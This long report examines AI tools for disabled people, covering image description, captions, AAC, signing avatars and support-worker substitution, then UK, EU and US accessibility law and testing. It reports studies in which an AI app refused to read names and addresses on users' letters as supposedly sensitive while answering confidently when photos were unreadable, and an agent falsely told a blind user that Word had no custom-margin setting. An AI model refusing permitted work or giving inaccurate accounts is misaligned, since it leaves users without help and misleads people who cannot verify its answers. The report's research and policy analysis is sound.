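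The American Foundation for the Blind describes a survey of AI users in which 51% of blind and low-vision users relied on AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Among the blind and low-vision users, 93% used the descriptions to read text, and about three-quarters used them to find out things like what was in a can. Because the survey covered AI users, it provides little information about blind people who can't afford the tools or have given up on them.

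Of the 622 users, 57% rated the descriptions mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 8% extremely accurate. Disabled users gave slightly higher ratings than nondisabled users, perhaps because they were comparing the AI descriptions with having none at all, or because they missed errors that a sighted person would see.

In a survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users said a mistake in an AI description had hurt them at some point, compared with 9% of nondisabled users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest this is because blind users cannot check a description by looking and more often use AI for important things such as medical and financial documents. Frequency of use probably matters too. If one description in 2,000 did some harm, about 17% of people who got one description a day would be harmed within a year, but fewer than 3% of people who got one a week. The survey therefore shows that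 the people who gain most from the technology also suffer most from its mistakes, but not that any single description is more dangerous for a blind person.

One person in the survey used AI to read and fill in tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. Some of the AI's answers would have caused serious filing mistakes, but the person checked with a human first. Another person photographed a tube of skin medication, asked for the directions, and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day".

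Both people avoided harm, one by asking someone and the other because the answer was absurd. But a wrong dose for a bottle of tablets would have sounded reasonable.

Privacy affects whether people want to use AI for such papers. 60% of users would rather have AI than a human read sensitive information if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users would prefer AI if the images went to a technology company. The blind claimant cannot easily find out what his app does with a photo of his letter.

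### How often the answers are wrong

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. Twenty blind and low-vision people used the researchers' app, VisionPal, for two weeks in late 2024. The app describes a user's photo in one sentence and then answers questions about it. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released that year, and worked much like Seeing AI, an established app for blind people. The researchers then checked 551 photo descriptions and the answers to 549 questions that could be answered from the photos.

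Of the first descriptions, 91.8% contained no errors. In an earlier study by the same group, which used an older kind of model, only 32% of descriptions matched what a human would say about the scene. The studies scored accuracy differently, but the improvement is clearly large.

Answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable, especially when people asked about text.

| VisionPal's response | All 549 questions | 156 questions about text or graphics |
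|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 63% | 41% |
| Contained something false | 22% | 35% |
| Refused to answer | 11% | 18% |
| No response, or ignored the question | 4% | 6% |

The false answers were often hard to notice, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. VisionPal also refused to read names or addresses on some people's letters, apparently because the model treated them as sensitive, but it transcribed one man's letter about his salary in full. When a photo was too poor to read, VisionPal tended to answer confidently instead of asking for a better photo.

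Participants nevertheless rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. The low ratings usually came from people who had discovered a mistake. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould on it, and the app's answer was no, but a friend with him could see the mould. Without the friend, he might well have given that answer a good rating.

An official letter usually raises several questions. If someone asks for the amount, the deadline and the phone number, and each answer has a 35% chance of containing something false, the chance that all three are free of errors is 27%. Newer models very probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did. At an error rate of 5%, the chance would rise to 86%, but about one person in seven would still get at least one answer with an error.

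All the participants had experience with such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the AI alone, but some still asked it about medication doses. About one entry in six contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial information, even though participants knew the researchers were collecting their photos. People who say they would not share a private letter with a technology company may still do so when nobody else is there to read it.

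### Help with using a computer

AI can also help blind people use software they find hard to operate. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an add-on for the screen reader NVDA made mostly by researchers at Microsoft. When a user gets stuck, AskEase collects a screenshot, the structure of the window and what the screen reader has just said. It then gives instructions for using the keyboard instead of the mouse, one step at a time. The user can move between steps without leaving the program they are working in.

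Twelve blind people tried unfamiliar tasks in Microsoft Word or Excel, two with AskEase and two with whatever they normally used for help, mostly chatbots and search engines. They had 20 minutes for each pair of tasks. On average, they completed 1.5 of the two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools. They also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase.

This is a strong result for such a small study, since the same people worked under both conditions and the researchers varied the order. The comparison still favoured AskEase somewhat, because its makers chose the tasks and picked people who did not know the software well. One developer did better without AskEase, completing both tasks in under eight minutes by having a coding agent write scripts. AskEase's answers also depended on how people phrased their questions. One woman wanted seven-digit numbers padded with zeros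 and asked how to make them all "start with 0", so it gave instructions for adding a single zero.

With AskEase, the user carries out each step and hears the result from the screen reader, which reads the program's own code. If the AI names the wrong button, the screen reader will say something different. A blind person can therefore check the AI's instructions in a way they can't check a photo description.

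AI agents go further and do the clicking and typing themselves. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent to use on their own computers for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and completed 52.5% of the commands. It finished part of another 34% and made no useful progress on the rest. The researchers later ran the same commands on four other models, which completed between 38% and 49%.

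The agent did well when a command matched a visible button, such as changing the font, but worse when the right option was inside a menu or dialog box. In one case it wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins. A sighted user might spot the option while the agent searched, but a blind user has more reason to believe the report. A partly completed task can also cause trouble, because the user has to find out what the agent changed before finishing or undoing it.

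Some participants did not let the agent handle banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped trying types of task that had failed before. The 52.5% therefore covers only tasks that people were willing to give the agent. A benefit claim involves the same kind of information that some participants withheld.

There is less evidence on agents that complete web forms for disabled people. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) describes one session in which a man with low vision used the voice controls of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. He is a computer engineer with advanced knowledge of AI, so his experience is a poor guide to how most claimants would manage.

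Form-filling agents need to stop and ask when they don't know an answer. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an agent that reached a required question on a feedback form, asked a simulated user what to write and entered the reply word for word. It then submitted the form without asking again because the user had already given permission. On a PIP form, where the distance a person can walk helps to decide the award, an invented answer could lead to someone losing their benefit. A blind claimant would also need the agent to read every answer back before submitting the form, even if they had already given permission to send it.

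### Captions and speech devices

Hanuschock and Silverman found a similar pattern among 842 people who use AI captions. Caption errors had harmed 24% of the deaf and hard-of-hearing users (13 of 54), compared with 4% of nondisabled users. With only 54 people in that group, the true share could easily be as low as 15% or as high as 37%, but even 15% is well above 4%. One user's captions showed the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

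Of all caption users, 64% thought human captions were better than AI captions, 22% thought them equally good and 14% preferred AI. Most of these users can hear, so they could compare the captions with the speech, which makes their opinions good evidence about quality. Their opinions are weaker evidence about what deaf people should use, because human captioners are seldom available for unplanned conversations, such as those in a corridor or at a reception desk. AI captions are most valuable in these conversations, where there is often no alternative.

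When an event is scheduled in advance, the organiser can book an interpreter. RNID's *Access to Work* (2026), a survey of 358 people by the UK charity for deaf people and the volunteer-run group DeafATW, describes a manager whose first language is British Sign Language and who was given speech-to-text software on a laptop instead of an interpreter for a training course. The trainer stood too far from the microphone and did not understand why she needed it. She only just passed, while a colleague who reported to her scored 100% and was promoted over her.

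Captions also involve work that hearing people don't notice. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people who use AI captions every day, 47% have to set them up or ask for them at least half the time. A public office can do this work for them by switching on the captions and placing the microphone properly before the person arrives.

People who cannot speak, or whom others find hard to understand, may use a device or app that speaks for them. This is called augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). AI can give these devices more natural voices and predict what the user is typing, which helps because typing is much slower than talking. Only 27 people in the American survey used AAC. Of these, 30% said others always understood their device's voice and 52% said others mostly did. Separately, 22% said the voice did not represent them at all.

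Better prediction could save a lot of effort, but it could also change what someone says. Suppose a man in a benefits assessment wants to say "I can wash if someone helps me". He types the first three words, and the device offers "I can wash myself". He might accept the suggestion because each word takes him several seconds to type, and the assessor would then hear a clear sentence that could lose him his care money. He needs to be able to turn the suggestions off and correct the record later.

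Assistive tools may also fail to work with each other. One person in the survey called AI captions "horrible" at transcribing the speech of some AAC devices. Phone assistants use similar speech recognition, so callers who use AAC devices may have the same trouble as the callers with atypical speech discussed earlier.

### Signing avatars

Some companies offer avatars, computer-generated figures that sign, for BSL users who find written captions hard to follow. *BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) reports that UK public services have begun to use automated or AI-assisted BSL, for instance to translate information about rail disruption. At least one supplier uses technology to support human translators instead of replacing them.

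The best argument for avatars is that interpreters are scarce. Germany has about 850 sign language interpreters for roughly 80,000 people, and they aren't on station platforms to sign last-minute track changes. *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* (Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues, 2025) tested an avatar that signs train announcements. Nine expert users of German Sign Language watched it through a headset, then repeated what they had understood. On average, they understood fewer than half of the parts of each sentence.

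The avatar did not move its mouth or change its facial expression, and both carry meaning in sign languages. The signs for the city of Hanover and for "blue" differ only in the shape of the mouth. Some viewers saw "3" where the avatar had signed "13". In a message about a benefits appointment, that mistake could send someone to the office on the wrong day.

The study had few participants, used an early prototype and did not test how well the same people understood a human signing the announcements. Some participants missed the start of a sentence because they were still looking at the headset's menu. Better avatars exist or will soon, so the result is a weak guide to what the technology can achieve. But it is a good reason for an agency to ask deaf people to repeat a message back before publishing it.

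RNID's *AI and British Sign Language* (2025) gives reasons to expect AI to progress more slowly with BSL than with spoken languages. Accurate AI needs large amounts of data, which don't exist for signed languages. The systems also rely on a written form of the language, which BSL doesn't naturally have, and they have trouble with details such as the hands. The data shortage might ease as companies record more signing, but a written version will always leave out some of what the face and body convey.

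Hickman and colleagues distinguish translation of a fixed text, where a fluent signer can correct the result before anyone relies on it, from live interpreting, where an error can affect a diagnosis or an interview before anybody notices. They report that public bodies are mostly piloting AI for translation, because it cannot yet interpret reliably. A checked avatar video of a standard notice could reasonably add to what deaf people have now, but an avatar could not replace an interpreter in a medical appointment.

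Deaf organisations object less to the technology than to how public bodies buy it. In their foreword to Hickman and colleagues' report, the heads of the British Deaf Association and the World Federation of the Deaf complain that developers bring in deaf people to approve nearly finished systems. The British Deaf Association wants the government to support a framework that sets expectations for the quality and safety of AI BSL. RNID's *Groundbreaking public dialogue on AI and BSL begins* (2026) announced a joint project by seven deaf charities to work out with signers where AI translation would be appropriate. It warns that poorly made systems could create new barriers and endanger BSL.

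These groups also want to protect interpreters' work, so an agency might suspect them of overstating the problems. But deaf people depend on interpreters for more than translation. In RNID's survey, 89% of BSL users who work with interpreters said it was important to have the same ones regularly, mostly because those interpreters learn the jargon of the job. If avatars took the routine assignments, fewer people might be able to make a living as interpreters, and the difficult assignments would then be harder to fill.

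### AI in place of a support worker

Access to Work is a DWP scheme that pays for help disabled people need in their jobs beyond what their employer must provide. It covers help such as interpreters, equipment and support workers. Spending on support workers rose 125% in real terms, from £101 million in 2018–19 to £227 million in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *The Access to Work scheme* (2026). This gives DWP a strong financial reason to look for cheaper kinds of help.

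Some applicants say that Access to Work has suggested AI. RNID reports that in some cases the scheme offered AI captions as a cheaper substitute for a notetaker or for a speech-to-text reporter, who types live captions. In RNID's survey, 8% of people (about 29) had been offered equipment or support that they had not asked for and that did not suit them. That figure includes every kind of unsuitable offer, so the number offered AI captions must be smaller.

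Claire Glasman, who has cerebral palsy and works for the disabled women's group Winvisible, has had a support worker for 32 hours a week since 2016. Her grant ended in August 2025, and in June 2026 she was still waiting for a decision on its renewal. Foot reported in *Disabled people are told AI bots can replace support workers* that Glasman told MPs she had been informed in the first assessment call that AI could replace her support worker. She said this would burden the disabled employee. DWP apologised for the delay and said it was looking into her case, but its reply did not mention AI.

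These accounts show that the suggestion has come up, but not how often, or whether DWP encourages its staff to make it. Officials gave MPs another explanation for falling awards, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). They said that DWP, while rushing to clear a backlog, had mistakenly funded some "job aides", who help with tasks such as admin, for the whole working week when about a fifth of it would have been right. They added that BSL interpreters are in a different category. Yet of the people in RNID's survey who had most recently renewed an award, 35% said that DWP had reduced it although their needs had not changed.

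At the same hearing, Sir Peter Schofield read out a letter from a customer with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Writing a brief for a client had upset her so much that she would have given up without her support worker, who calmed her down, drew the information out of her in conversation and used an AI tool to help write the answers into the form. The AI may well have saved them an hour of drafting. A chatbot could have drafted the answers without the support worker, but only if the customer had been able to start.

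A fair trial would therefore add the AI tool while the support worker is still there. If the person finds they need fewer hours, they can say so. Taking the worker away first means the employee discovers at work what the tool can't do, and getting the help back may take a long time. In November 2025, DWP took an average of 109 working days to process an application.

### Does personal AI excuse an inaccessible service?

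An agency might ask why it should spend money on accessible letters if a blind person's phone can read any letter. This argument has some merit. Personal AI already works on papers that no agency will ever convert, including old records, handwritten notes and letters from private landlords. Users can ask it for the deadline first and the legal notes later. It also costs little to run. Each question to AskEase cost the researchers about half a US cent. An agency with a fixed budget could reasonably fix its most important forms first and rely on personal AI for documents that few people read.

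The argument is a much weaker reason not to fix the important forms, because it shifts the work of dealing with inaccessibility onto disabled people. The largest part of that work is checking the AI's answers. Suppose an agency sends an inaccessible letter to 20,000 blind people, and each spends ten minutes photographing it and checking the answers. That is more than 3,300 hours for one mailing. One person at the agency could probably correct the template in a few weeks, and every later letter would benefit too.

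The user also has to buy a recent phone or computer, pay for a connection and learn to use the tool. Some people find the apps hard to use. Blind and low-vision people in the American survey asked above all for better ways to take a picture, such as being told to move the camera left or right. Someone who recently lost their sight, or whose hands shake, may not be able to photograph a page.

Relying on AI to read letters can also reduce privacy. A sighted claimant can read a letter from the agency without showing it to anyone, but if the letter is inaccessible, a blind claimant has to show it to another person or to the company behind an AI app. Only 17% of disabled users in the survey would choose AI for sensitive papers on those terms. An agency that sends inaccessible letters in effect makes that choice for the rest.

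Finally, the user bears the consequences of the AI's mistakes. The person with the inaccessible tax forms would have been responsible for the wrong return, even though the forms had forced them to rely on AI. The agency can say that it never recommended the app. DWP can recover a Universal Credit overpayment whoever caused it, so a claimant who misreports their earnings because an app misread a payslip will normally have to repay it.

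Accessibility overlays are programs that companies add to their websites to repair accessibility faults automatically, for instance by adding descriptions to images. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that overlays can conflict with screen readers, hide faults and mislead companies into thinking they comply with the rules. Critics also say that overlays make companies feel less responsible for accessibility. Personal AI is better in one respect, because the user chooses it and can switch it off. But agencies, like these companies, could use it as an excuse not to make their own services accessible.

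Accessible services also make personal AI work better. Kodandaram and colleagues gave their agents the program's list of labelled controls along with a screenshot, because models have trouble finding the right place on the screen from an image alone. Proper button labels therefore help agents as well as screen readers. Accessible letters could help in the same way. If an agency printed a code that opened the full text on the claimant's phone, the app would not have to interpret a blurred date, and people who did not want to use AI could use a screen reader instead.

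## What does the law require before a service goes live?

An agency cannot lawfully rely on claimants' own AI apps to make its services usable. Public bodies in the UK, the EU and the US must make their own websites and phone apps accessible, and in the UK and the EU new ones must comply from launch. The law is much vaguer about phone assistants that misunderstand callers and risk scores that treat claimants unequally. General equality law covers both failures, but it is usually enforced only after someone affected complains. From December 2027, the EU will require checks on software that helps decide benefits before agencies start using it.

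Several dates moved in 2026, and in early December they stood as follows.

| Law | What it covers | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | All public services and functions | October 2010; public sector equality duty April 2011 | Equality and Human Rights Commission; individuals in court |
| 2018 accessibility regulations (UK) | Public websites and apps | Websites September 2020 at the latest; apps June 2021 | Equality and Human Rights Commission; Equality Commission for Northern Ireland |
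| Automated decision rules (UK) | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 | Information Commissioner's Office |
| Web Accessibility Directive (EU) | Public websites and apps | Websites September 2020 at the latest; apps June 2021 | National bodies |
| European Accessibility Act (EU) | Listed products and services, mostly commercial | 28 June 2025 | National authorities |
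| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Includes tools for deciding benefits | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for public authorities' older systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| Section 508 (US) | Federal agencies' technology | Current standards January 2018 | Agencies, through complaints; courts |
| Web rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act (US) | State and local government websites and apps | 26 April 2027 for populations of 50,000 or more; 26 April 2028 for smaller bodies and special districts | Justice Department; individuals in court |

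### The United Kingdom

The *Public Sector Bodies (Websites and Mobile Applications) (No. 2) Accessibility Regulations 2018* contain the most detailed duty. The Department for Education's guide for its staff, *Public Sector Bodies (Websites and Mobile Applications) Accessibility Regulations 2018*, gives WCAG 2.2 as the standard and describes the scope as essentially anything people use through a web browser or app. A public body may leave a fault unfixed if fixing it would be a disproportionate burden, but it must assess the burden and explain its decision in its accessibility statement.

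Nobody has to approve a public website before it goes live. The Government Digital Service tests a sample of sites and apps, sends each public body a report and normally allows 12 weeks to fix any problems. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can then investigate or go to court, according to Harris, a writer on digital accessibility.

A breach of the 2018 regulations counts as a failure to make a reasonable adjustment under the Equality Act 2010. Under that Act, if the way a body provides a service puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the body must take reasonable steps to remove the disadvantage, without charging them. The duty is anticipatory, so a provider has to plan for what disabled people in general will need and cannot wait until, for example, a deaf person asks. What counts as reasonable depends on cost, practicality and the body's resources, so the extent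 of the duty may be uncertain until a court rules.

The Act's public sector equality duty is the closest thing to a test before launch. It requires a public body to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity when it makes a decision, such as buying an AI system. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in 2020, in a case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition to look for wanted people. It ruled that the force had breached the duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept that as an excuse.

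Nobody had to prove that the police software was biased. By the same reasoning, an agency buying a voice assistant should ask how well it understands callers with atypical speech before switching it on. But the duty concerns how an agency reaches a decision, so one that found the assistant worked poorly for some groups, weighed that seriously and launched anyway might still have complied.

Data protection law adds rules for significant decisions that software makes with no meaningful human involvement. The UK used to prohibit these decisions, with narrow exceptions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human who can intervene. The change took effect on 5 February 2026,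 according to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says that a stricter rule still applies to automated decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes health information. The Act's relaxation of the rules therefore does little for an agency that wants a computer to refuse disability benefits without human involvement. The agency would need the claimant's explicit consent, or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

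Both rules have a large gap because they apply only to decisions that software makes entirely by itself, as Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) explains. If a model flags a request for a Universal Credit advance and a DWP official then refuses it, the decision probably counts as a human one in law, even though the model determined whose request the official checked. Whether the rules apply therefore depends largely on how much an official must do for their involvement to count as meaningful. The ICO consulted on draft guidance about these rules until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

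In welfare, regulators have so far held inquiries more often than they have imposed penalties. In May 2024 the EHRC began investigating whether DWP had broken equality law in how it treated disabled people during health assessments. The ICO looked into algorithms in welfare and social care and reported in January 2023 that it had found no evidence of harm to claimants, noting that people made the final decisions. That was more than two years before DWP published the uneven results of its advances model.

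### The European Union

Blake Morgan's *Ensuring public sector websites and mobile apps are accessible* explains that the UK's 2018 regulations implemented an EU law, the Web Accessibility Directive. The directive still binds the EU's 27 member states, which must monitor their public websites and apps and handle complaints. The usual technical reference is a European standard, EN 301 549, which includes WCAG 2.1 up to level AA.

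Irish websites that had a simplified review scored 55.25% on average in 2025, up from 46.1% in 2024, according to the National Disability Authority's *Ireland's Annual Monitoring Report 2025*. Simplified reviews rely heavily on automated tools, so this is a rough measure. The average is still low five years after the deadline for existing websites, which suggests that public bodies have had little to fear from breaking the rules.

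The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility Act, mainly concerns businesses. It covers smartphones, ticket machines, consumer banking and online shops, among other things, but not benefits offices. It affects public bodies mostly as buyers, because their tenders for listed products must include its accessibility requirements. In November 2025, French disability associations took four supermarket chains to court over their shopping websites, in one of the first cases after the Act took effect.

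The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that public authorities use to decide whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or whether to cut, stop or reclaim them. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system, must examine its data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

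Article 16(l) also obliges providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of the two directives. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, the Act has no technical accessibility standard of its own, and the duty applies only where a system already falls within the scope of EU accessibility law. For a benefits tool, the duty would cover a web page where claimants enter their details, but not the formula that turns those details into a decision.

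All these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

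Since August 2026, as scheduled, providers have had to design chatbots and voice assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must also meet any accessibility requirements that apply, so an on-screen notice that a screen reader cannot read is not enough.

### The United States

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy, build and use technology that disabled members of the public and staff can use. It covers America.gov and the Social Security Administration's website. People can complain to the agency and, if that fails, sue. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a blind FBI employee to sue over inaccessible software. The Southeast ADA Center's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) reports that the government's latest annual assessment found stronger purchasing practices, but that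 agencies still fall short of their legal obligations.

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments. In 2024 the Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1 AA as the accessibility standard for their websites and apps, including any that a contractor provides, so a county is responsible for the accessibility of a chatbot it gets from a supplier. Larger governments were originally due to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended the deadline by a year for every government.

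The department argued that governments lacked the staff and money to comply and would face lawsuits. It also argued that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content on a large scale, and that governments were using it to produce a great deal of new content that might be inaccessible. The last point is a strange reason to wait, since another year of such content means more to repair. The department accepted that disabled people might have to ask for accessible versions of documents and wait for them.

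Governments still have a general duty under the ADA not to discriminate, and individuals can sue for a court order and their legal fees. LFLegal's *Now There's a Lawsuit* (2026) argues that the Act has required digital accessibility since 1996. Until the rule takes effect, though, a blind person has to persuade a court that a chatbot denies them equal access, which is harder than pointing to a criterion it fails.

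The compliance dates could change again. The National Federation of the Blind has sued over the delay and over a similar one at the Department of Health and Human Services (Disability Scoop, *Trump Administration Sued Over Delay Of Accessibility Rules*, 2026). The health department's rule covers organisations that receive its funding, and those with 15 or more employees now have until 11 May 2027 to comply (Department of Health and Human Services, *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability*, 2026). The Justice Department also plans to look for ways to make its own rule cheaper to follow (National Association of Counties, *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements*, 2026).

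Federal enforcement has weakened as well. In January 2024 the Justice Department settled with Service Oklahoma, a state licensing agency, over inaccessible phone apps. But at the end of August 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services sided with states that were suing it and asked a court to strike out parts of federal regulations that favoured serving disabled people in the community over placing them in institutions (News From The States, *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement*, 2026). The Justice Department declined to defend the regulations, and in September a judge removed the references to "integration" (NPR, *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities*, 2026). People who lose home care because of an algorithm, as in Arkansas, could have relied on those regulations, because losing care at home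 can force someone into an institution.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities underlies many of these laws. It commits states to promoting accessible technology at an early stage, when it costs least. The UK and the EU are parties to it, while the US signed it in 2009 but has never ratified it. People in the UK cannot sue under the convention, though courts may use it to interpret other laws.

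### Three faults under these laws

The laws differ most in how they treat faults outside the interface. The table compares how they treat a chat reply that a screen reader never announces, a phone agent that cannot recognize the speech of a caller with dysarthria, and a fraud model that wrongly flags disabled people more often than others.

| Fault | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced chat reply | 2018 regulations, from launch | Web Accessibility Directive, from launch | Federal: Section 508, only in general terms. State and local: web rule from April 2027 or 2028 |
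| Phone agent that cannot understand a caller | Reasonable adjustments and equality duty, both before launch | Mainly national equality law | Federal: Section 508 requires a way to operate it without speech. State and local: ADA rules on communication |
| Biased risk score | Equality duty before launch, discrimination claims afterwards | AI Act from December 2027, or August 2030 for older public systems | Mainly lawsuits after the fact |

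WCAG criterion 4.1.3, on status messages, covers replies that a screen reader doesn't announce, and a tester using a screen reader can find this fault in minutes. The main gap is in US federal services, because the Section 508 standards adopted WCAG 2.0 and the criterion was only added in version 2.1, in 2018. If screen readers didn't announce America.gov's replies, a blind user would have to rely on a broader requirement that people can operate the technology without sight.

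An agency may launch a service with a known fault even when the rule is clear. The Government Digital Service opened GOV.UK Chat knowing that some Android keyboard users could not select its links, a fault it had listed as failing a grade A criterion.

The phone agent falls outside most web accessibility law because a phone line is neither a website nor an app. Even inside an app, the agent could pass a WCAG check while getting most of a person's words wrong. A WCAG check can show that the microphone button has a name and that the keyboard can reach it, but the criteria were never meant to measure whether the model behind an interface understands the person using it.

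Other rules require an alternative to speaking to an automated phone agent. Under Section 508, technology that takes speech as input must offer at least one way to operate it without speech. The Social Security Administration's bot, which ignored John McGing's key presses, would be hard to reconcile with this rule if callers could get through only by speaking. ADA regulations require state and local governments' automated phone systems to work in real time with relay services. In Britain, the duty to make reasonable adjustments very probably requires a keypad option or a quick route to a person.

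None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for atypical speech. That may be reasonable for a caller with severe dysarthria, who needs an alternative such as a keypad more than a slightly better speech recogniser. It is less satisfactory for someone who cannot use a keypad either because their cerebral palsy affects both speech and hands.

Accessibility law does not apply to the biased risk score, because the score has no screen for claimants to use. In Britain, a practice that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the public body using it can show it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Fraud prevention is clearly a legitimate aim, so a case would depend on whether the score is a proportionate way to prevent fraud, and a claimant would need figures that only the department holds.

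The AI Act should eventually do more, because providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias themselves. An agency might argue that its model is not high-risk because it only selects claims for checking and does not decide who is eligible. That argument would be weaker if a high score settled the outcome in practice. In a 2023 credit-scoring case, the EU's highest court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law when a lender relies heavily on it.

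The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also removes an obstacle to testing by letting developers and users of AI systems, high-risk or not, process sensitive data such as disability where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The EU gives biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools as an example of why this matters. DWP had too few answers to its equality questions to test its model for disability bias. An EU agency in the same position would now have a basis in the AI Act for using such data, but the amendment does not require anyone to collect it.

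In the US, regulations under the ADA forbid state and local governments from using methods that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people. But the successful cases against Idaho and Arkansas rested mainly on procedural failures, such as inadequate letters and a missing public notice, and they came after people had lost care.

### Is general equality law enough?

There is a good case against writing special rules for AI. Equality law applies whatever the technology, so it already covers a phone agent or a risk score and will cover whatever agencies buy next, whereas detailed standards go out of date, as Section 508's did. Courts have also applied equality law to new situations. In 2021 the High Court in London found that the UK government had failed to make a reasonable adjustment for Katie Rowley, a Deaf woman, when it broadcast two Covid-19 briefings without a British Sign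 Language interpreter.

But that ruling came about nine months after the second briefing. Discrimination claims against public services in Britain normally have to start within six months, and the person has to know that something went wrong and why. Rowley could see that there was no interpreter, but someone whose advance arrives three days late cannot see that a model flagged them, or that it flags people with their condition too often. Callers whose speech a system fails to recognise may blame the way they speak, as the blind users of the Turkish banking chatbots blamed their choice of words. Winning a case can also take years, as it did in Idaho, and compensating one claimant does not necessarily make the agency test its system on anyone else.

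The objection is weaker against the phone agent, because a disabled people's organisation can ring the line, show that it fails and point to a duty that applied before launch. It is strongest against the risk score, because any evidence is held inside the agency. The public sector equality duty is supposed to prompt the agency to look for it, but outsiders usually have to go to court or wait for freedom of information requests to succeed to find out whether it did.

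The AI Act lets equality bodies check an AI system without waiting for a victim. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the national market surveillance authority for the documents the Act requires on a system, and the authority must obtain them from the developer or the agency if necessary. However, most of these documents are not required for benefits tools until December 2027.

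## How should accessibility be tested before rollout?

Agencies can find most of these faults before launch, whether or not the law requires testing, but no single test finds them all. An automated scan can detect an unlabelled button but not a wrong answer about benefits, and testing the answers will not reveal that a keyboard user cannot reach the question box. It makes sense to start with the scan, which is cheap, followed by an expert audit with assistive technology, sessions in which disabled people try to complete tasks, tests of the AI model with results by group, and finally a limited live pilot.

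### Automated scans

An accessibility scanner checks a page's code against fixed rules, for example that every image has a text description and every button has a name. Many scanners are free and finish in seconds, so a team can run one after every change. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) describes how university staff used the scanner axe-core to find and fix more than 1,000 problems on over 300 pages, with no false alarms.

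Automated scanners miss many accessibility barriers. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes how the Government Digital Service built a page with 143 deliberate barriers and ran ten tools on it. The best tool found 41% of them, including those it only flagged for a person to check. Google's developer tools found 17%, and 42 barriers were missed by all ten. In a later version with 13 tools, the best fully detected 40% and the worst 13%, according to *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*. DWP's *How to do accessibility testing* tells teams to run three scanners together and expect to find up to half of the common barriers.

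Results on real pages are similar. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with expert audit reports on 24 pages from scholarly websites. Axe-core found 28 of the 78 faults in the reports (36%) and raised only three alarms that were not in the reports. *Flow-A11y* (2026) gives a range of 30% to 57% for independent estimates.

*InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which popular scanners together covered only a sixth of the WCAG criteria. That figure and the 40% can both be true, because websites break a few criteria very often and scanners cover those. Chat windows are harder to scan, since many of their faults appear only when something changes on the screen. The Government Digital Service's page had no date pickers, tabs or similar interactive parts, as one reader of its blog complained, and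 some of the auditors whose reports Mishra and colleagues used had run axe themselves. The 40% is therefore probably too high for a chatbot, which fits with the audit of 106 chatbots that scored well but still had critical faults.

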